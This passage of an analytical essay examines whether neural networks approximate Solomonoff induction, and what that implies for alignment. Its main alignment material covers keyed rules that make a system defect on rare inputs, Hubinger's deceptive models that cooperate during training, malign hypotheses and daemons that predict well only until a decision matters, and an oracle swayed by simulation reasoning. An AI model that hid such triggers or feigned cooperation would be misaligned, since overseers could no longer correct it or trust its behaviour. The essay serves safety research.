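Schmidhuber's version, S_Fast, is the same up to a constant factor except that it has 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|).

These priors remove some of the differences between programs and networks. The short program described earlier runs through every setting of a trillion 16-bit weights to find a function that no setting computes. Its running time adds more than 16 trillion bits to its Kt value, so a speed prior gives it almost no probability.

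Speed priors also predict well. Filan and colleagues prove that when a polynomial-time program generates the data, the number of errors S_Kt and S_Fast make grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence. For random data from a distribution that a computer can estimate in polynomial time, the expected extra loss of S_Kt after n steps is at most of order √(n log n). They left open whether S_Fast has a similar guarantee for random data.

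The keyed function, however, runs quickly. Suppose that its code takes 5,000 bits, its key takes 256, and computing a million answers takes a billion steps. A speed prior then adds a penalty of about 30 bits for running time to the program's 5,256 bits, so it learns the function almost as well as M. An efficient learner cannot learn the function, so the speed prior must be infeasible to compute.

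Filan and colleagues prove the general version with another diagonal argument. If a computer could closely approximate S_Kt in polynomial time, it could also generate, in polynomial time, a sequence that contradicts every prediction. This is impossible because S_Kt makes only a logarithmic number of errors on sequences generated in polynomial time. The same holds for S_Fast. The methods they give take exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt.

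They also show that when a polynomial-time program p generates the sequence, a computer can approximate S_Fast along that sequence in polynomial time. But the number of steps includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), which counts as a constant because p doesn't change as the sequence grows. If p contains a 256-bit key, the key alone contributes a factor of 2^512, or about 10^154.

A speed prior penalises programs that take a long time to run, whereas parities and keyed functions are hard to learn because they take a long time to find. The speed bias that Hubinger considers also concerns running time, so neither adjustment to the universal prior would make it predict which functions gradient descent reaches.

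### Rules of conduct that training could miss

A behavioural rule can be short to describe but infeasible to learn by training. For example, a system might cooperate on every input except those for which a keyed function returns twenty zero bits, which is about one input in a million. Describing this rule takes a few thousand bits. Even if training rewarded defection on exactly those inputs, the network could only memorise the cases it had seen. A person who had the key and could edit the weights might still build the rule in by hand.

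The hardness theorems concern most functions in a large family, such as those defined by a random key or a random subset. Abbe and Sandon note that a designer who already knows the function can start with weights that compute it. So the theorems don't show that training cannot produce a system with a particular goal, such as maximising hydrogen or doing what its developers want.

Training is much more likely to produce such a goal if an incomplete version already earns some extra reward. Gradient descent can learn the parts one by one if each helps separately, as each bit does in the majority rule. But when the parts help only all together, as in parity, a short description gives little reason to expect training to produce the goal. Hubinger's deceptive system needs a long-term goal, knowledge of its own training, and the inference that cooperating now will protect the goal. Knowledge of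 training may be useful by itself, but a long-term goal without the inference could reduce reward. The parity results don't establish whether training would get through these stages.

Extra information in the data can also remove the obstacle. Suppose each training example for the 200-bit parity includes the running answer after every position. For each position, the learner then only has to decide whether that bit affects the running answer. This splits one problem with 2^200 possibilities into 200 problems with two possibilities each. Similarly, a cipher's key is easy to recover from examples that reveal the cipher's internal state after the first round.

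Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs come from a favourable distribution. Suppose that each of the 200 bits is 1 in only 1% of examples, and that S contains 100 positions. Among the examples where a given bit is 1, the parity of the bits in S is 1 about 57% of the time if that bit belongs to S, and about 43% of the time if it doesn't. Roughly 100,000 examples are enough to tell whether nearly every bit belongs to S. A curriculum that starts with inputs that are mostly 0s could therefore teach a network a rule that it couldn't feasibly learn from uniformly random inputs.

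A trained system can also use methods that gradient descent would not find for the problem itself. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Vaintrob remarks that a network with suitable concepts of language and logic can solve parity in polynomial time, using a more elaborate method than the solution the Bayesian prior favours. A language model that has read about Gaussian elimination can write a program for it and run it on the examples in its prompt. The statistical-query limit applies to what the weights learn from averaged gradients, not to what the system then works out.

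Ordinary text contains many intermediate steps, in proofs, textbooks and commented code, so a language model seldom has to infer a rule from inputs and answers alone. Reinforcement learning that gives a single reward at the end of a long task gives much less guidance about these steps. But a system that already reasons well can work out some of the missing steps itself, including steps towards a goal its developers did not intend.

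## Predicting with a mixture of programs and predicting with one network

Even if training could find every function with a short program, a deployed network would still be a single hypothesis, which can make far more errors than Solomonoff's average over all the programs that fit the data.

### Fourteen against a million

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, compare the mixture with a method that selects one hypothesis. The method follows the minimum description length (MDL) principle. After each observation it picks the hypothesis with the smallest total of

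(bits to describe the hypothesis) + (bits to describe the data with its help),

and predicts the next symbol from that hypothesis alone. A hypothesis of prior weight w takes log2(1/w) bits to describe, so the method picks whichever hypothesis has the highest posterior probability. Poland and Hutter regard training a neural network with a suitable penalty against overfitting as an approximation to this method.

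Error here is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible symbol, summed over all symbols and steps. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture's expected total error is at most ln(1/w), however long the data. For the selected hypothesis, the general bound is 21/w. With w = 2^−20, or about one in a million, the mixture's bound is about 14 and the selected hypothesis's bound is about 22 million. A version of MDL that makes a separate selection for each possible next symbol takes more work but has a bound of about 1/w, or a million.

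Counting mistakes shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that every hypothesis predicts each symbol with certainty:

1. When the selected hypothesis makes a mistake, the data rule out that hypothesis and perhaps no other.
2. Only hypotheses with a prior weight of at least w can come before the true one. All the weights add up to at most 1, so at most 2^20 hypotheses weigh that much. The method can therefore make about a million mistakes.
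3. If the hypotheses vote instead, with their weights as votes, each mistaken vote rules out at least half of the surviving weight.
4. The surviving weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^−20, so the vote is wrong at most 20 times.

Poland and Hutter give a case in which the error does reach order 1/w. The data are an endless run of 1s, and there are 2^20 hypotheses with nearly equal weights. One predicts 1s forever. Each of the others predicts a switch to 0s at a different point, so each new 1 rules out only the hypothesis that expected the switch there. Hypotheses with earlier switches have slightly more weight, and the true hypothesis has the least. The selected hypothesis therefore keeps predicting a switch at the next symbol, and it is wrong 1,048,575 times in a row. At the start, the mixture gives that switch a probability of only about one in a million, because all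 the other hypotheses predict a 1.

| Method | Total squared error in this case |
|---|---|
| Mixture | about 1.3 |
| MDL, separate selection for each possible symbol | about 524,000 |
| MDL, one selected hypothesis | about 2.1 million |

A single hypothesis can also have infinite log loss. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, a coin is either fair or always gives 0, with equal prior weights. After one 0, the method selects "always 0", which assigns probability 0 to the next flip being 1. The mixture assigns it probability 1/6, so its loss if a 1 occurs is 2.6 bits.

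### What narrows the gap

The error in the run of 1s depends on many rivals that weigh about as much as the truth and fail one at a time. Weighting by program length removes them here because specifying the switch takes extra bits, but a complicated truth has no such advantage over its rivals.

Sometimes the total error is large but harmless. Poland and Hutter describe a case where the true hypothesis is a fair coin and the alternatives are coins with smaller and smaller biases. The total error again grows in proportion to 1/w, but the error per step falls roughly as 1/n for an extremely long time, so no single forecast is far wrong for long. For independent observations, they cite results that guarantee that predictions improve quickly if the hypotheses' weights decrease quickly enough.

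How the learner chooses its single hypothesis matters even more. Suppose it draws one at random from the posterior after each symbol, instead of taking the most probable. In the run of 1s, the chance of a mistake with m surviving hypotheses is 1/m, and these chances add up to about 13.4 expected mistakes. For any set of hypotheses that predict with certainty, the expected number of mistakes is at most ln(1/w), about 14 here. On handwritten digits, Mingard and colleagues found that training resembles such a random draw, at least for common functions. If that holds more widely, a million mistakes is too high an estimate for trained networks.

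All these figures assume the learner chooses again after every symbol, but engineers usually freeze a network before deploying it. Suppose a network is trained on 500,000 ones, and training draws one of the 548,576 surviving hypotheses. This hypothesis has only about a 0.2% chance of switching within the next thousand symbols. But if it does, the frozen network predicts 0s from then on, whereas a learner that chose again would drop the hypothesis after one mistake.

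Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proves that the selected hypotheses eventually agree with the truth in total variation. The theorem holds for any countable set of hypotheses that includes the truth, and it doesn't assume that the observations are independent or that their source is stable. Agreement in total variation means that the largest difference between the probabilities the selected hypotheses and the truth give to any event shrinks to zero, even for events that concern the whole remaining future. A hypothesis that predicts well now but would change its forecasts at some distant date therefore cannot stay selected forever. It can stay selected for a very long time, though, and in the run of 1s the agreement comes only after a million symbols.

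### Nearly the best hypothesis

In practice, training does not find the exact minimum of its objective. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) study how much of the MDL guarantee still holds when the learner chooses a hypothesis that is only close to the minimum. They multiply the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis by a factor λ, which sets how strongly the objective penalises complexity, and consider two ways the learner can fall short of the minimum.

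The first kind of shortfall is a fixed number of bits, C. If λ is at least 1, the total error is finite, and its bound is proportional to λ · 2^(C/λ) / w. At λ = 1, a shortfall of ten bits raises the bound by a factor of 1,024. For the same shortfall, setting λ to 10 reduces λ · 2^(C/λ) from 1,024 to 20, so a stronger penalty makes the method less sensitive to poor optimisation. Li and colleagues also show that the bound's dependence on C and w is close to the best possible in general.

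When λ is below 1, the total error can be infinite because the method penalises memorising too little. For example, with λ = 1/2 and a long record of n fair coin tosses, a hypothesis that contains all the tosses counts as about n/2 bits, while the true hypothesis, a fair coin, needs n bits to describe the data. The method may then select the memorised record, which gives no reliable prediction of the next toss.

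The second kind of shortfall is a percentage, and no value of λ is enough for it. On a million fair tosses, a shortfall of 1% allows about 10,000 extra bits. A hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 55% needs only about 7,000, so it remains acceptable however long the record grows, and its errors add up without limit. Engineers describe this kind of shortfall when they report that a loss is within 1% of the best achievable. The theorem implies only that being this close to the minimum doesn't guarantee that a network's errors die out, and the network may still predict well.

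### A single network that predicts like a mixture

A single network can also give weight to several possibilities, because its next-token probabilities can match the forecasts of a mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks to match the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture.

The method relies on a property of log loss. Suppose the training sequences come from many different programs, and 75% of the sequences that start with 0101 continue with a 0. A network that has seen 0101 minimises its expected loss by giving 0 a probability of 75%. A Bayesian mixture makes the same forecast if each program's prior weight is its frequency in the training data. If random coin flips produce the programs, short ones appear more often, and the mixture is M. The preference for short programs then comes from the data, whatever the network's own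 inductive bias.

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated programs in a variant of Brainfuck with seven instructions and 17 output symbols. They limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each for 500,000 training steps on batches of 128 sequences. They also trained networks on two simpler data sources, one of which has a known optimal predictor.

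For that source, the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, and a method called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, both matched this method on sequences of 256 bits. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

Nobody can compute M, so Grau-Moya and colleagues could not compare their networks with it exactly on sequences from random programs. They instead calculated an upper limit on M's loss from a shortened version of the program that had printed each sequence. Every network's loss was below this limit, but the researchers describe the limit as rather loose. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more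 accurate on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share Solomonoff induction's universality.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. A network matches a Bayesian mixture exactly only if it can represent the mixture and training reaches the global minimum of the loss. They discuss Falck and colleagues' test of whether language models meet a condition that Bayesian forecasts must satisfy when the order of the observations doesn't matter. The current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts the model would make after seeing one more observation. The language models systematically violated this condition, which Genewein and colleagues attribute to the gap between real networks and the ideal one.

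### Small average errors and rare environments

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* calculates how much this distance affects prediction error. Let η be the network's expected extra log loss over a whole sequence, in bits, compared with the mixture. The extra squared error is at most 0.69·η when averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, but it can be of order η/w in a single environment of weight w.

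For example, suppose that the mixture assigns probability 2^-20 to the way sequences from some environment begin, and that after this beginning the network's next 10,485 forecasts are replaced with 50/50 forecasts. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but under the mixture only one sequence in 2^20 begins this way, so η is at most 0.01. In the environment itself, every sequence does. If its symbols are certain, the replaced forecasts produce a squared error of about 5,200, compared with a limit of about 14 for the exact mixture.

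So the factor of 1/w returns when a network only approximates the mixture. The network can have a low average loss and still behave very poorly in rare situations, including any that matter for safety. The remedy is to train on those situations. If a family of rare tasks makes up 1% of the training data, the bound for that family depends on that 1%, however rare the tasks are elsewhere.

### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

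Companies train language models mainly on human text, and researchers disagree about whether the result resembles M. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that it does. Their proof turns a language model into a set of programs:

1. A language model can compress a text, because a coding method can store each token of probability p in about log2(1/p) bits.
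2. A program for the text consists of this compressed code, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for continuing the text.
3. The trained weights are the same for every text, so Wan and Mei build them into the universal machine.
4. Summing 2^−length over all seeds gives a computable prior that is never larger than M on that machine.
5. Lower training loss means shorter codes, which brings the computable prior closer to M.

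They also show that, after normalisation, this prior predicts the next token with approximately the language model's own probabilities.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters adds 16 trillion bits to the machine's description, so the invariance constant between this machine and a compact one could be trillions of bits. The same construction would also work for a crude predictor that only counts letters, which illustrates Sterkenburg's complaint that every computable learner approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine. Wan and Mei do report a practical benefit, which is that a model's text classification improved more with the examples it was least confident about than with those it was confident about. But many kinds of learner would gain more from difficult examples.

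Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) disagree in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that minimising log loss only fits the probabilities in the training data and does not weight hypotheses by program length. They also say that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the constructed prior is already close to Solomonoff's.

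They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digits from a set of 177,591 programs. They compared each model with a simple method that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this method a tenth of its prior weight can never trail it by more than log2(10), or 3.32 bits. All 26 language models exceeded this limit, trailing by 4.5 to 128 bits after 24 symbols, with a median of 36.5. On sequences of 256 symbols, the deficits of the three models closest to the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, while some other models kept falling further behind.

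Those three results are compatible with a mixture that gives the counting method a smaller weight, between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. A mixture seems a much less plausible explanation for the models that kept falling behind. The models are small by current standards, and Zenil and colleagues exempt recent systems such as Fable and Astra, which they think also construct explicit programs and other symbolic models.

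Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, compare language models' predictions with an exact posterior. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a machine with five distinct instructions, and computed the posterior over these programs for each task. They then tested language models with up to 675 billion parameters, along with frontier systems, on inferring a program's behaviour from a few examples. The models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, yet 45 of the 46 sets of probabilities that the researchers could examine were farther from the exact posterior than random guessing among 0, 1 and "stop". Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the posterior.

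The prompts did not describe the machine or its weighting, so Ozelim and Zenil caution that the gap doesn't show irrational reasoning. A model could be doing correct Bayesian inference with a different prior. They therefore use the dominance bound as a test that works for any prior. On 86.7% of 23,998 sequences, the models had already lost more than ten bits. If the models are mixtures, their weight on the truth was below 1/1,024 in those cases.

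As Zenil and colleagues say, the log-loss objective does not itself favor short programs. But the results of Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that a network trained with it can learn to favor them from the data. On human text, the ideal network predicts like a mixture over the sources of that text, weighted by how often each occurs, so a common legal formula gets a high weight even if its description is long. Language models may therefore predict somewhat like Bayesians without using anything close to the universal prior.

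### Two kinds of uncertainty

The network prior is a distribution over settings of the weights, and training narrows it down. A trained network's predictions in context form a separate distribution, over possible continuations of a text. This second distribution changes as the network processes more of the text, while the weights stay the same.

Suppose half of all training runs produce networks that give answer A to some unfamiliar question with 99% confidence, and the other half produce networks that give answer B with 99% confidence. A mixture over the weights would give each answer 50%. A single network gives its answer 99%, and its output doesn't show that another random seed would have led to the opposite answer. A network that is well calibrated on its training data can still have this problem on a question that the data did not settle.

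An ensemble, which averages the forecasts of separately trained networks, recovers part of the mixture. How much it recovers depends on how the networks differ. Their predictions can be very similar on ordinary test data. In the million training runs on handwritten digits, for example, errors were so rare that two runs disagreed on fewer than four of the 100 test images on average. The differences can be much larger on unfamiliar inputs, as the repeated fine-tunings of BERT showed. Agreement between networks on test data is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on unfamiliar inputs.

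A small ensemble also misses rare hypotheses. If only one training run in a million produces a particular function, ten networks will almost certainly not include it. This is harmless if the function is a bad one, but a small ensemble therefore lacks the mixture's guarantee for true hypotheses with low weight.

### Outvoting a goal

If actions were chosen by a weighted vote among hypotheses about how to act, an odd goal with 1% of the weight would have little influence on a decision that the other 99% opposed. But if training a single network produces that goal in one run out of a hundred, then one deployed network in a hundred will pursue it, with no other hypotheses to outvote it.

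Ensembles help when most training runs turn out well. Suppose five networks act by majority vote, and each independently has a 10% chance of having an unintended goal. The chance that at least three have such a goal is about 0.9%. But if each network's chance is 90%, the chance of a bad majority rises to about 99.1%, so voting is worse than using one network. These figures hold only if the networks fail independently, and networks trained on the same flawed rewards may all fail together.

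Hubinger suggests that combining several models might make up a deficit of ten bits. By the same arithmetic, about one network in a thousand would be aligned with such a deficit, so a group of ten would contain an aligned one only about 1% of the time. Even a much larger group would help only if the developers could recognise the aligned network or give it a veto.

A mixture gives no permanent protection either, because new evidence changes the weights. Genewein and colleagues explain that for any single task with positive weight in the training data, some prompt makes an ideal mixture predictor almost certain of that task. Suppose a pattern of behaviour starts with a weight of one in a million, and each token of a conversation is twice as likely under it as under the alternatives. After 20 tokens the pattern has even odds, and after 30 the odds are about a thousand to one in its favour.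 Genewein and colleagues add that for most priors no prompt can hold the predictor at a fixed blend of two tasks, since more evidence tends to favour one of them. Solomonoff's mixture has a related weakness if some of its hypotheses are malign.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the comparison with a mixture. Log loss rewards a network for assigning 75% probability to an answer that is right 75% of the time. If the network instead earns a reward for each correct answer, its best policy is to give that answer every time. This training can make the network put nearly all its probability on one answer even when it still represents both possibilities internally.

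A trained network may also have several competing tendencies, such as giving accurate answers and pleasing the user, and the context determines which one prevails. Training can suppress a tendency in the situations covered by the training data and leave it intact in others. Hubinger's comparison gives each system a single objective and measures the length of that objective's description. If a network has several tendencies, the lengths of their descriptions do not determine which one will control its behaviour in a new situation.

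## Whether hostile hypotheses carry over to small circuits and trained networks

Solomonoff's mixture has a small total error over a long sequence, but some of its programs may predict well only as long as that suits an agent inside them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that such malign hypotheses could dominate the universal prior whenever somebody uses it to make an important decision. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument and answers the main objections. If the same thing could happen in a trained network, its developers could infer little from accurate predictions throughout training about what it would do afterwards.

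### Universes inside short programs

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes one way people might use a powerful predictor. A person will spend a year in a sealed room thinking about a problem. Instead of waiting, others ask the predictor what that person will write at the end, and act on its answer.

If the predictor uses the universal prior, the argument runs as follows:

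1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. M ignores running time, so a long simulated history adds almost nothing to a program's length.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes. The program doesn't have to describe the inhabitants, because they arise from simple laws.
3. The inhabitants discover that their universe has a short program. They infer that its behaviour affects the predictions of anyone, in any universe, who uses the universal prior.
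4. They work out where people use such predictions for important decisions, and which part of their own universe a program would probably read out as its output.
5. They make that part match what those people have observed, so their program continues to fit the data.
6. When an important decision comes, they change the output to get the outcome they want.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8×8 square and 2 bytes to specify which cell to read and when. With the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The estimate assumes that a pattern this small could lead to intelligent life, which is a guess.

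### The cost of pointing at a room

An honest program for the sealed room also simulates a universe, namely ours. But it then has to pick out one room among all places and times, and specify how events there become bits. Suppose that our universe takes A bits to describe and the room takes a further B bits. A hostile universe and its output rule take C bits. The inhabitants can't copy every stream of data at once, so they choose among the streams that interest them. If they choose this one with probability 2^−D, the hostile hypothesis has more weight than the honest one when

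C + D < A + B.

With made-up figures of A = 400, B = 300, C = 130 and D = 200, the hostile hypothesis is 2^370 times as probable.

D can be small because the inhabitants ignore every place where nobody uses the universal prior for anything important, while the honest program has to distinguish the room from all those places. Xu calls this advantage the anthropic update. Xu roughly estimates that the inhabitants would care about only one decision in a thousand, and about between one universe in a million and one in a billion, because the reference machine gives their own universe a short program only in those universes. Ignoring everything else gives them an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

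Xu compares this to a programming language that deletes every character unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and a command called exec runs such text as ordinary Python. The shortest version of nearly any program is therefore exec followed by quoted Python code, which bypasses any safety features of the outer language. Similarly, the shortest program for our observations might work by simulating a universe that someone else inhabits.

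### Whether the inhabitants can control the output

Xu argues that a program for a hostile universe needs no extra instruction telling it when to stop predicting correctly. The universe's inhabitants decide when to switch, and their reasoning follows from the laws and starting pattern that the program already contains. This is Xu's reply to the objection that a program that predicts correctly and then turns hostile must be longer than one that always predicts correctly, as was true of the program that printed 01 five hundred times and then switched to 1s.

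Michael Cohen argues against the fourth step in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). He models each program as a Turing machine with work tapes, which hold the simulated universe, and an output tape that the machine can write on but never read. The inhabitants therefore can't observe what their universe outputs. In one of his examples, the machine has 80 instructions, and each may write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 2^127, and the inhabitants have no evidence for any of them. Cohen adds that if they believe somebody is running their universe because its output matches some data, they have good reason to leave everything alone, since a wrong bit could end the simulation.

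In the comments, Christiano answers that honest hypotheses face the same problem, since very few output rules read a particular camera on Earth. He thinks that many more rules would read something an advanced civilisation could control, such as the highest-energy events in its universe or patterns in star-sized clumps of matter. The inhabitants could use many such channels at once. They could also pursue the plan with 1% probability, a penalty of just 7 bits.

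Cohen's rough estimates in the same discussion add up to 96 bits for a civilisation that arises, finds a usable channel and carries out the plan. He estimates 30 bits for a harmless program that makes the anthropic update directly, which would give it 2^66 times the civilisation's weight. But his ranges overlap, at 47 to 277 bits for the civilisation and 18 to 100 for the harmless program, and nobody knows how to calculate either figure.

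Other objections concern the inhabitants' motives. Simulating other universes would take resources they could use elsewhere, and civilisations with opposite aims might cancel one another out. Xu replies that one effort could influence many universes, and that a single simple universe may have most of the influence under any given reference machine. Even a hundred equally placed civilisations could each act with a probability of 1% instead of competing. Xu also suggests defending against such influence by letting precise historical data determine the reference machine. The inhabitants would then have to simulate that history exactly to learn which machine to target.

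Another difficulty is that M is incomputable, so no inhabitant of a program can calculate it. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) prompted a discussion of whether the argument applies to approximations of M. One commenter proposes an approximation that gives equal weight to all N-bit programs that finish within T steps, and points out that it keeps M's main guarantees. A hostile universe can be included only if its whole history takes fewer than T steps to compute. Running the predictor takes up to 2^N · T steps, so the inhabitants could only estimate what it will do, though an estimate might be enough.

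Wyeth was originally sceptical for a different reason. He thought that if the universal prior correctly assigns a high probability to being in a simulation, then we should too, and there has been no attack. He has since partly changed his mind.

### One wrong prediction

In the comments on Xu's essay, John Wentworth objected that Solomonoff's guarantee rules out lasting influence by hostile programs. By the dominance bound, M's total log loss is at most the length of the honest program in bits. M loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less. If the honest program takes a million bytes, which is Xu's guess at the information needed to describe such a decision, M can make at most eight million such errors, however long it runs. Each attack also eliminates the attackers, because a program that has printed a wrong bit no longer fits the data.

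Wentworth concludes that the problem must disappear if M sees enough data before anyone asks it for a prediction, although nobody can calculate how much is enough. However, the bound doesn't limit when the errors happen or how much harm they do. A malign program that has always made the same predictions as the honest one keeps its relative weight, so its inhabitants can wait for a prediction that matters, such as one about the person in the sealed room, where a single wrong answer might be enough for their purposes.

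### Cutting out the agent

Hostile universes lose little weight in M because a program's weight does not depend on its running time. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asks whether they would disappear if computation were kept to a minimum. Specifically, he asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a "daemon". He defines a daemon as an agent inside a learned algorithm, where the agent predicts well only to further its own goals.

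His intuition is that the smallest circuit can't contain a daemon. At some point a daemon has to consider whether to predict well, and during training it always decides to. If an engineer replaced the gates that do this reasoning with a fixed "yes", the new circuit could never decide to predict badly. It would also make the same predictions during training with fewer gates, so the circuit with the daemon was not the smallest.

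To turn this into a proof, we would like a procedure that takes any circuit containing a daemon and returns a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. Christiano explains why no efficient procedure can do this for every circuit. Cryptographers can obfuscate a circuit by rewriting it so that it computes the same function but nobody can feasibly work out how. The daemon's reasoning about whether to predict well may then be spread over the whole circuit, with no separate group of gates to remove, so an efficient procedure would have to undo the obfuscation.

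Commenters point out that the procedure doesn't need to be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. Obfuscation also adds gates, so an obfuscated daemon is not the smallest circuit. Christiano believes the claim for much the same reason, but he doesn't think a proof can treat obfuscation as a special case. Obfuscated circuits are only one example of computations whose parts are thoroughly entangled, and a proof would have to cover all the others too.

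The claim also needs a definition of a daemon and some limit on which problems it covers. One commenter considers the task of simulating any Turing machine that the input describes. If the input describes a machine that simulates a person, even the smallest circuit for the task will simulate that person. Christiano accepts that the claim has to exclude problems like this, where the task requires an agent.

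Another commenter tries to get around the exclusion with a game in which a circuit learns to predict an opponent's moves, so it has to contain some model of the opponent. The opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games. During training, it therefore imitates a different agent, which chooses strategies whose best replies leave an opening for a strong counter-attack. The smallest accurate circuit also contains this agent. People who use the circuit win the training games, rely on its predictions in later games, and lose. The example shows that a small circuit can reproduce deception already present in its data, but not that a circuit would contain a daemon when nobody in the data was trying to deceive.

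### A small circuit that learns

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a more general argument, based on circuits that learn:

1. Take a collection of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit that does well on them contains a learning procedure. For each task, it searches for a model that performs well and then runs that model.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive model.
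3. Combine the collection into a single task, whose input specifies which of the original tasks to do.
4. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the one from step 1, so on some inputs it runs a deceptive model.

Requiring the whole circuit to be small does not make it search for small models, because finding the smallest model would take many extra gates. If the quickest search tends to find simple models, and the simplest models are deceptive, a small circuit has the same problem as the universal prior. Hubinger notes that the circuit is, in a sense, trying to solve the task, and that the deception comes from the model it finds.

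A commenter observes that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. The proof also doesn't depend on the circuit containing a search. The proof shows that two open questions are equivalent: whether the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks is ever deceptive on one of them, and whether the smallest circuit for a single task is ever deceptive. Only the first two steps support a positive answer, and they are assumptions.

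Another commenter doubts the first step, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know the solutions, but the smallest circuit could have good solutions built in and skip the search. Hubinger replies that a list of solutions grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. He would be surprised if anything could find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function much faster than a method like gradient descent. The commenter still expects a collection of good shortcuts to do better than a general search.

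In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to the question Christiano had posed. He then asked whether the search for small circuits ever causes deception itself, or whether deception always comes from something else, such as the search inside the circuit in Hubinger's example. If penalising computation does produce safe models, developers might be able to reward a model for using the same penalty in its own internal searches. Christiano considers it totally unclear whether this would work, but he doesn't think Hubinger's example is a reason to give up on the idea.

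### Nobody can find the smallest circuits

*The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021) describes the minimum circuit size problem. The task is to decide, from a function's complete table of answers and a number θ, whether some circuit with at most θ gates computes the function. The problem is in NP because a proposed circuit can be checked quickly by running it on every input. A fast method for solving it would rule out secure one-way functions, which most of modern cryptography requires. Allender and colleagues therefore think such a method is unlikely to exist, though in 2021 nobody knew whether the problem was among the hardest in NP.

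The obvious way to find the smallest circuit for a task is to try every circuit in order of size. There are more than 10^140 essentially different ways to connect 50 gates and 20 inputs, and no known method does much better in general. Training a network of fixed size involves no such search, and it doesn't reward the network for leaving gates unused. So even if someone proved that the smallest circuits are free of daemons, we would learn little about what gradient descent finds.

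### No room for a universe

A network with a trillion weights performs roughly two trillion additions and multiplications in one forward pass, which produces one token. Life on Earth took about 3.5 billion years to produce humans. Simulating that history in one forward pass would allow one operation for the whole planet every 15 hours. A million tokens of reasoning would allow about 18 operations per second, so networks of this size cannot simulate a universe in which agents evolve from simple laws.

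The weights would have to describe a hostile agent directly, so the agent would lose the short description it has in the universal prior. There, perhaps 128 bits are enough to specify laws and a starting pattern from which such agents evolve if the program runs long enough. Nobody knows how many bits a direct description would take, but it would have to include the knowledge and reasoning skills that evolution produces during the short program's run. The same limit applies to the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained to imitate Solomonoff's mixture, because the programs that generated their training data stopped far too early for a civilisation to arise.

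A network also has no obvious equivalent of the extra bits a program needs to locate a particular room in a simulated universe. It doesn't have to find a text's author in such a universe before it predicts the next token, so a malign hypothesis would have no such bits to save.

Local search is another obstacle, because gradient descent has to build an agent piece by piece. A half-formed civilisation that can't yet model our world doesn't improve any predictions, so training wouldn't reward the early stages. Gradient descent can more easily build an ordinary agent with a goal of its own, because planning and knowledge of the world are useful long before they are complete.

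Deploying a single frozen network increases the risk, however, because a network that acts against its users keeps all its influence until somebody notices and turns it off.

### A predictor that suspects a simulation

The limit on computation would matter less if a network could reach the same conclusion by reasoning, without simulating anything. A review in the comments on Xu's essay argues that the danger requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's observations, and enough intelligence to work out what kinds of civilisation are common across possible universes. The reviewer argues that it doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff induction, and expects it to apply to speed priors and neural networks too, if they are powerful enough.

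David Matolcsi (2024) gives an example in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. Humans ask an honest and extremely intelligent oracle whether their president will approve, ten years from now, of a decision to fight an alien civilisation or to give in to its demands. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But the oracle concludes that it is probably a simulation, because simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources and there may be millions of simulated copies for each real one. It also reasons that the likeliest simulators have values closer to the aliens' and will show the president approving if the humans give in, so it advises them to give in.

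Matolcsi attributes the failure mainly to the question the humans asked. They should have asked for expected value rather than the probability of a future observation, because a decision matters far more in the real world than in a brief simulation. He also thinks that probably none of this matters in practice in the intermediate term, because truthful oracles are hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

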